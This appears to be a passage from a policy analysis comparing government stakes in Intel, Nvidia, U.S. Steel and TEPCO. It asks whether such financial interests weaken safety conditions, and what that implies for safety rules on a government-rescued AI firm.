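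| Intel | About 10% of the company | Later payments, and part of any unusually high cash flow | The Commerce Department, except for rules in the CHIPS Act | Most negotiated conditions went, and the statutory ones stayed |
| Nvidia | 15% and later 25% of revenue from certain chips | A $4.5bn charge in one quarter, and lost sales | The president and the Commerce Department | The government loosened the limits but kept security checks |
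| U.S. Steel | No dividends or sale proceeds | The unpublished cost of running a plant it wanted to idle | The president or his representative | The plant stayed open |

Officials relaxed conditions where those negotiating for money also had power over the rules. The Commerce Department received the Intel shares and amended Intel's grant agreement. It also changed the export rule for Nvidia, which made the 25% payment possible. In Japan, the ministry that wanted TEPCO to earn more had no power to lift the ban. These cases fit the argument for giving a separate agency the sole right to waive safety conditions.

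A statute protected some conditions even without a separate agency. The Commerce Department removed the milestones it had negotiated with Intel but left the CHIPS Act's restrictions in place. The law constrained the government less in Nvidia's case, where it prohibited license fees but the administration collected much the same amount through a tariff. A safety law for a rescued AI firm would therefore need to cover the obvious ways around it, such as calling a release a preview.

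Separation cannot be essential, though, because the same president and department that gave way over chips held firm on Granite City. They had no money to gain from closing the plant, and they wanted to keep it open for its own sake. A condition can survive without an independent enforcer as long as the people in charge still support it, but a rescue that must last through several elections can't count on that support.

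None of the four cases quite follows the order that time inconsistency predicts, in which a government becomes an owner and then weakens its conditions. The US government relaxed its terms for Intel and Nvidia while it was arranging to get something from them, and concessions on the rules were part of the bargain, as they were when the Treasury sold shares back to GM. A safety condition may therefore be at greater risk when a government signs a deal than while it owns the shares.

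### Why four cases can't identify the cause

The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a government's financial interest. Japan had an independent regulator, a recent nuclear disaster and reluctant local voters. Any one of these might have kept the reactors off, and no other case in the table had any of them. Nvidia's restriction weakened even though the government owned no shares in the company, while TEPCO's survived under majority government ownership. These two cases don't show that government ownership protects safety, nor does Intel's case show that it destroys safety.

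The three American cases are not independent, because they involve the same president and commerce secretary, and mostly the same department, within about a year. That administration disliked many of the conditions attached to the CHIPS Act and cared a great deal about factory jobs. Its preferences alone could explain why Intel's workforce rules disappeared and Granite City stayed open.

These are also famous cases that left filings, announcements or lawsuits behind, so the list would miss a government that quietly ignored a breach at a smaller company. Only TEPCO's condition was mainly about preventing accidents or attacks at the company's own plant. Export limits protect national security, which is fairly close to AI safety, but Intel's milestones and U.S. Steel's plant closures have little to do with it.

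The CHIPS Act offers a better test because several chipmakers besides Intel won grants with similar conditions, and not all of them gave the government shares. Researchers could compare which milestones, workforce rules and profit-sharing terms the Commerce Department later relaxed for each company. If it released companies without a government stake from the same conditions as Intel, its dislike of the conditions would be the better explanation. If it relaxed them only for companies that handed over shares, the financial interest would be much harder to dismiss.
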